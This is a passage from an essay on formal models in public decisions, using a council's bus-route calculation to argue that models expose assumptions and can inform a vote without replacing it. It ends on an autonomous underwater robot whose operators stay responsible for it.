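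The model also makes assumptions visible, and in this respect formalisation and Sweeting's rereading support each other. Mathematicians could try doing without the parallel postulate partly because Euclid had written it down. Similarly, residents can object to the half-hour limit in the bus calculation only if they know about it. Implicit assumptions are much harder to reconsider. Von Foerster distrusted explicit statements because they turn into moralising, but his own objections to hierarchies and objectivity depend on exposing hidden decisions.

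Finally, a model can advise people while leaving the decision to them. The council could publish both sets of figures, explain that route 1 comes out ahead at half an hour and route 2 at an hour, and then vote. Since neither route comes out ahead in both cases, the councillors would have to decide for themselves and could not present their decision as the result of the calculation. Pangaro similarly asks designers whether their designs can enable people "to design more of their own choices".

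If each of the five things a formaliser supplies has only two settings, the calculation has 32 versions, and few councillors would read them all. Whoever picks which versions to show them has a good deal of influence over the vote. Busy people may also treat a single clear number as an order, whatever the note says about its assumptions.

The reply works only when there is someone to advise. A robot that steers itself by FSX at the bottom of a lagoon doesn't report to anyone before it moves. The people who switched it on can still recall it or change its program, and if it does harm, they can't excuse themselves by saying the robot chose.
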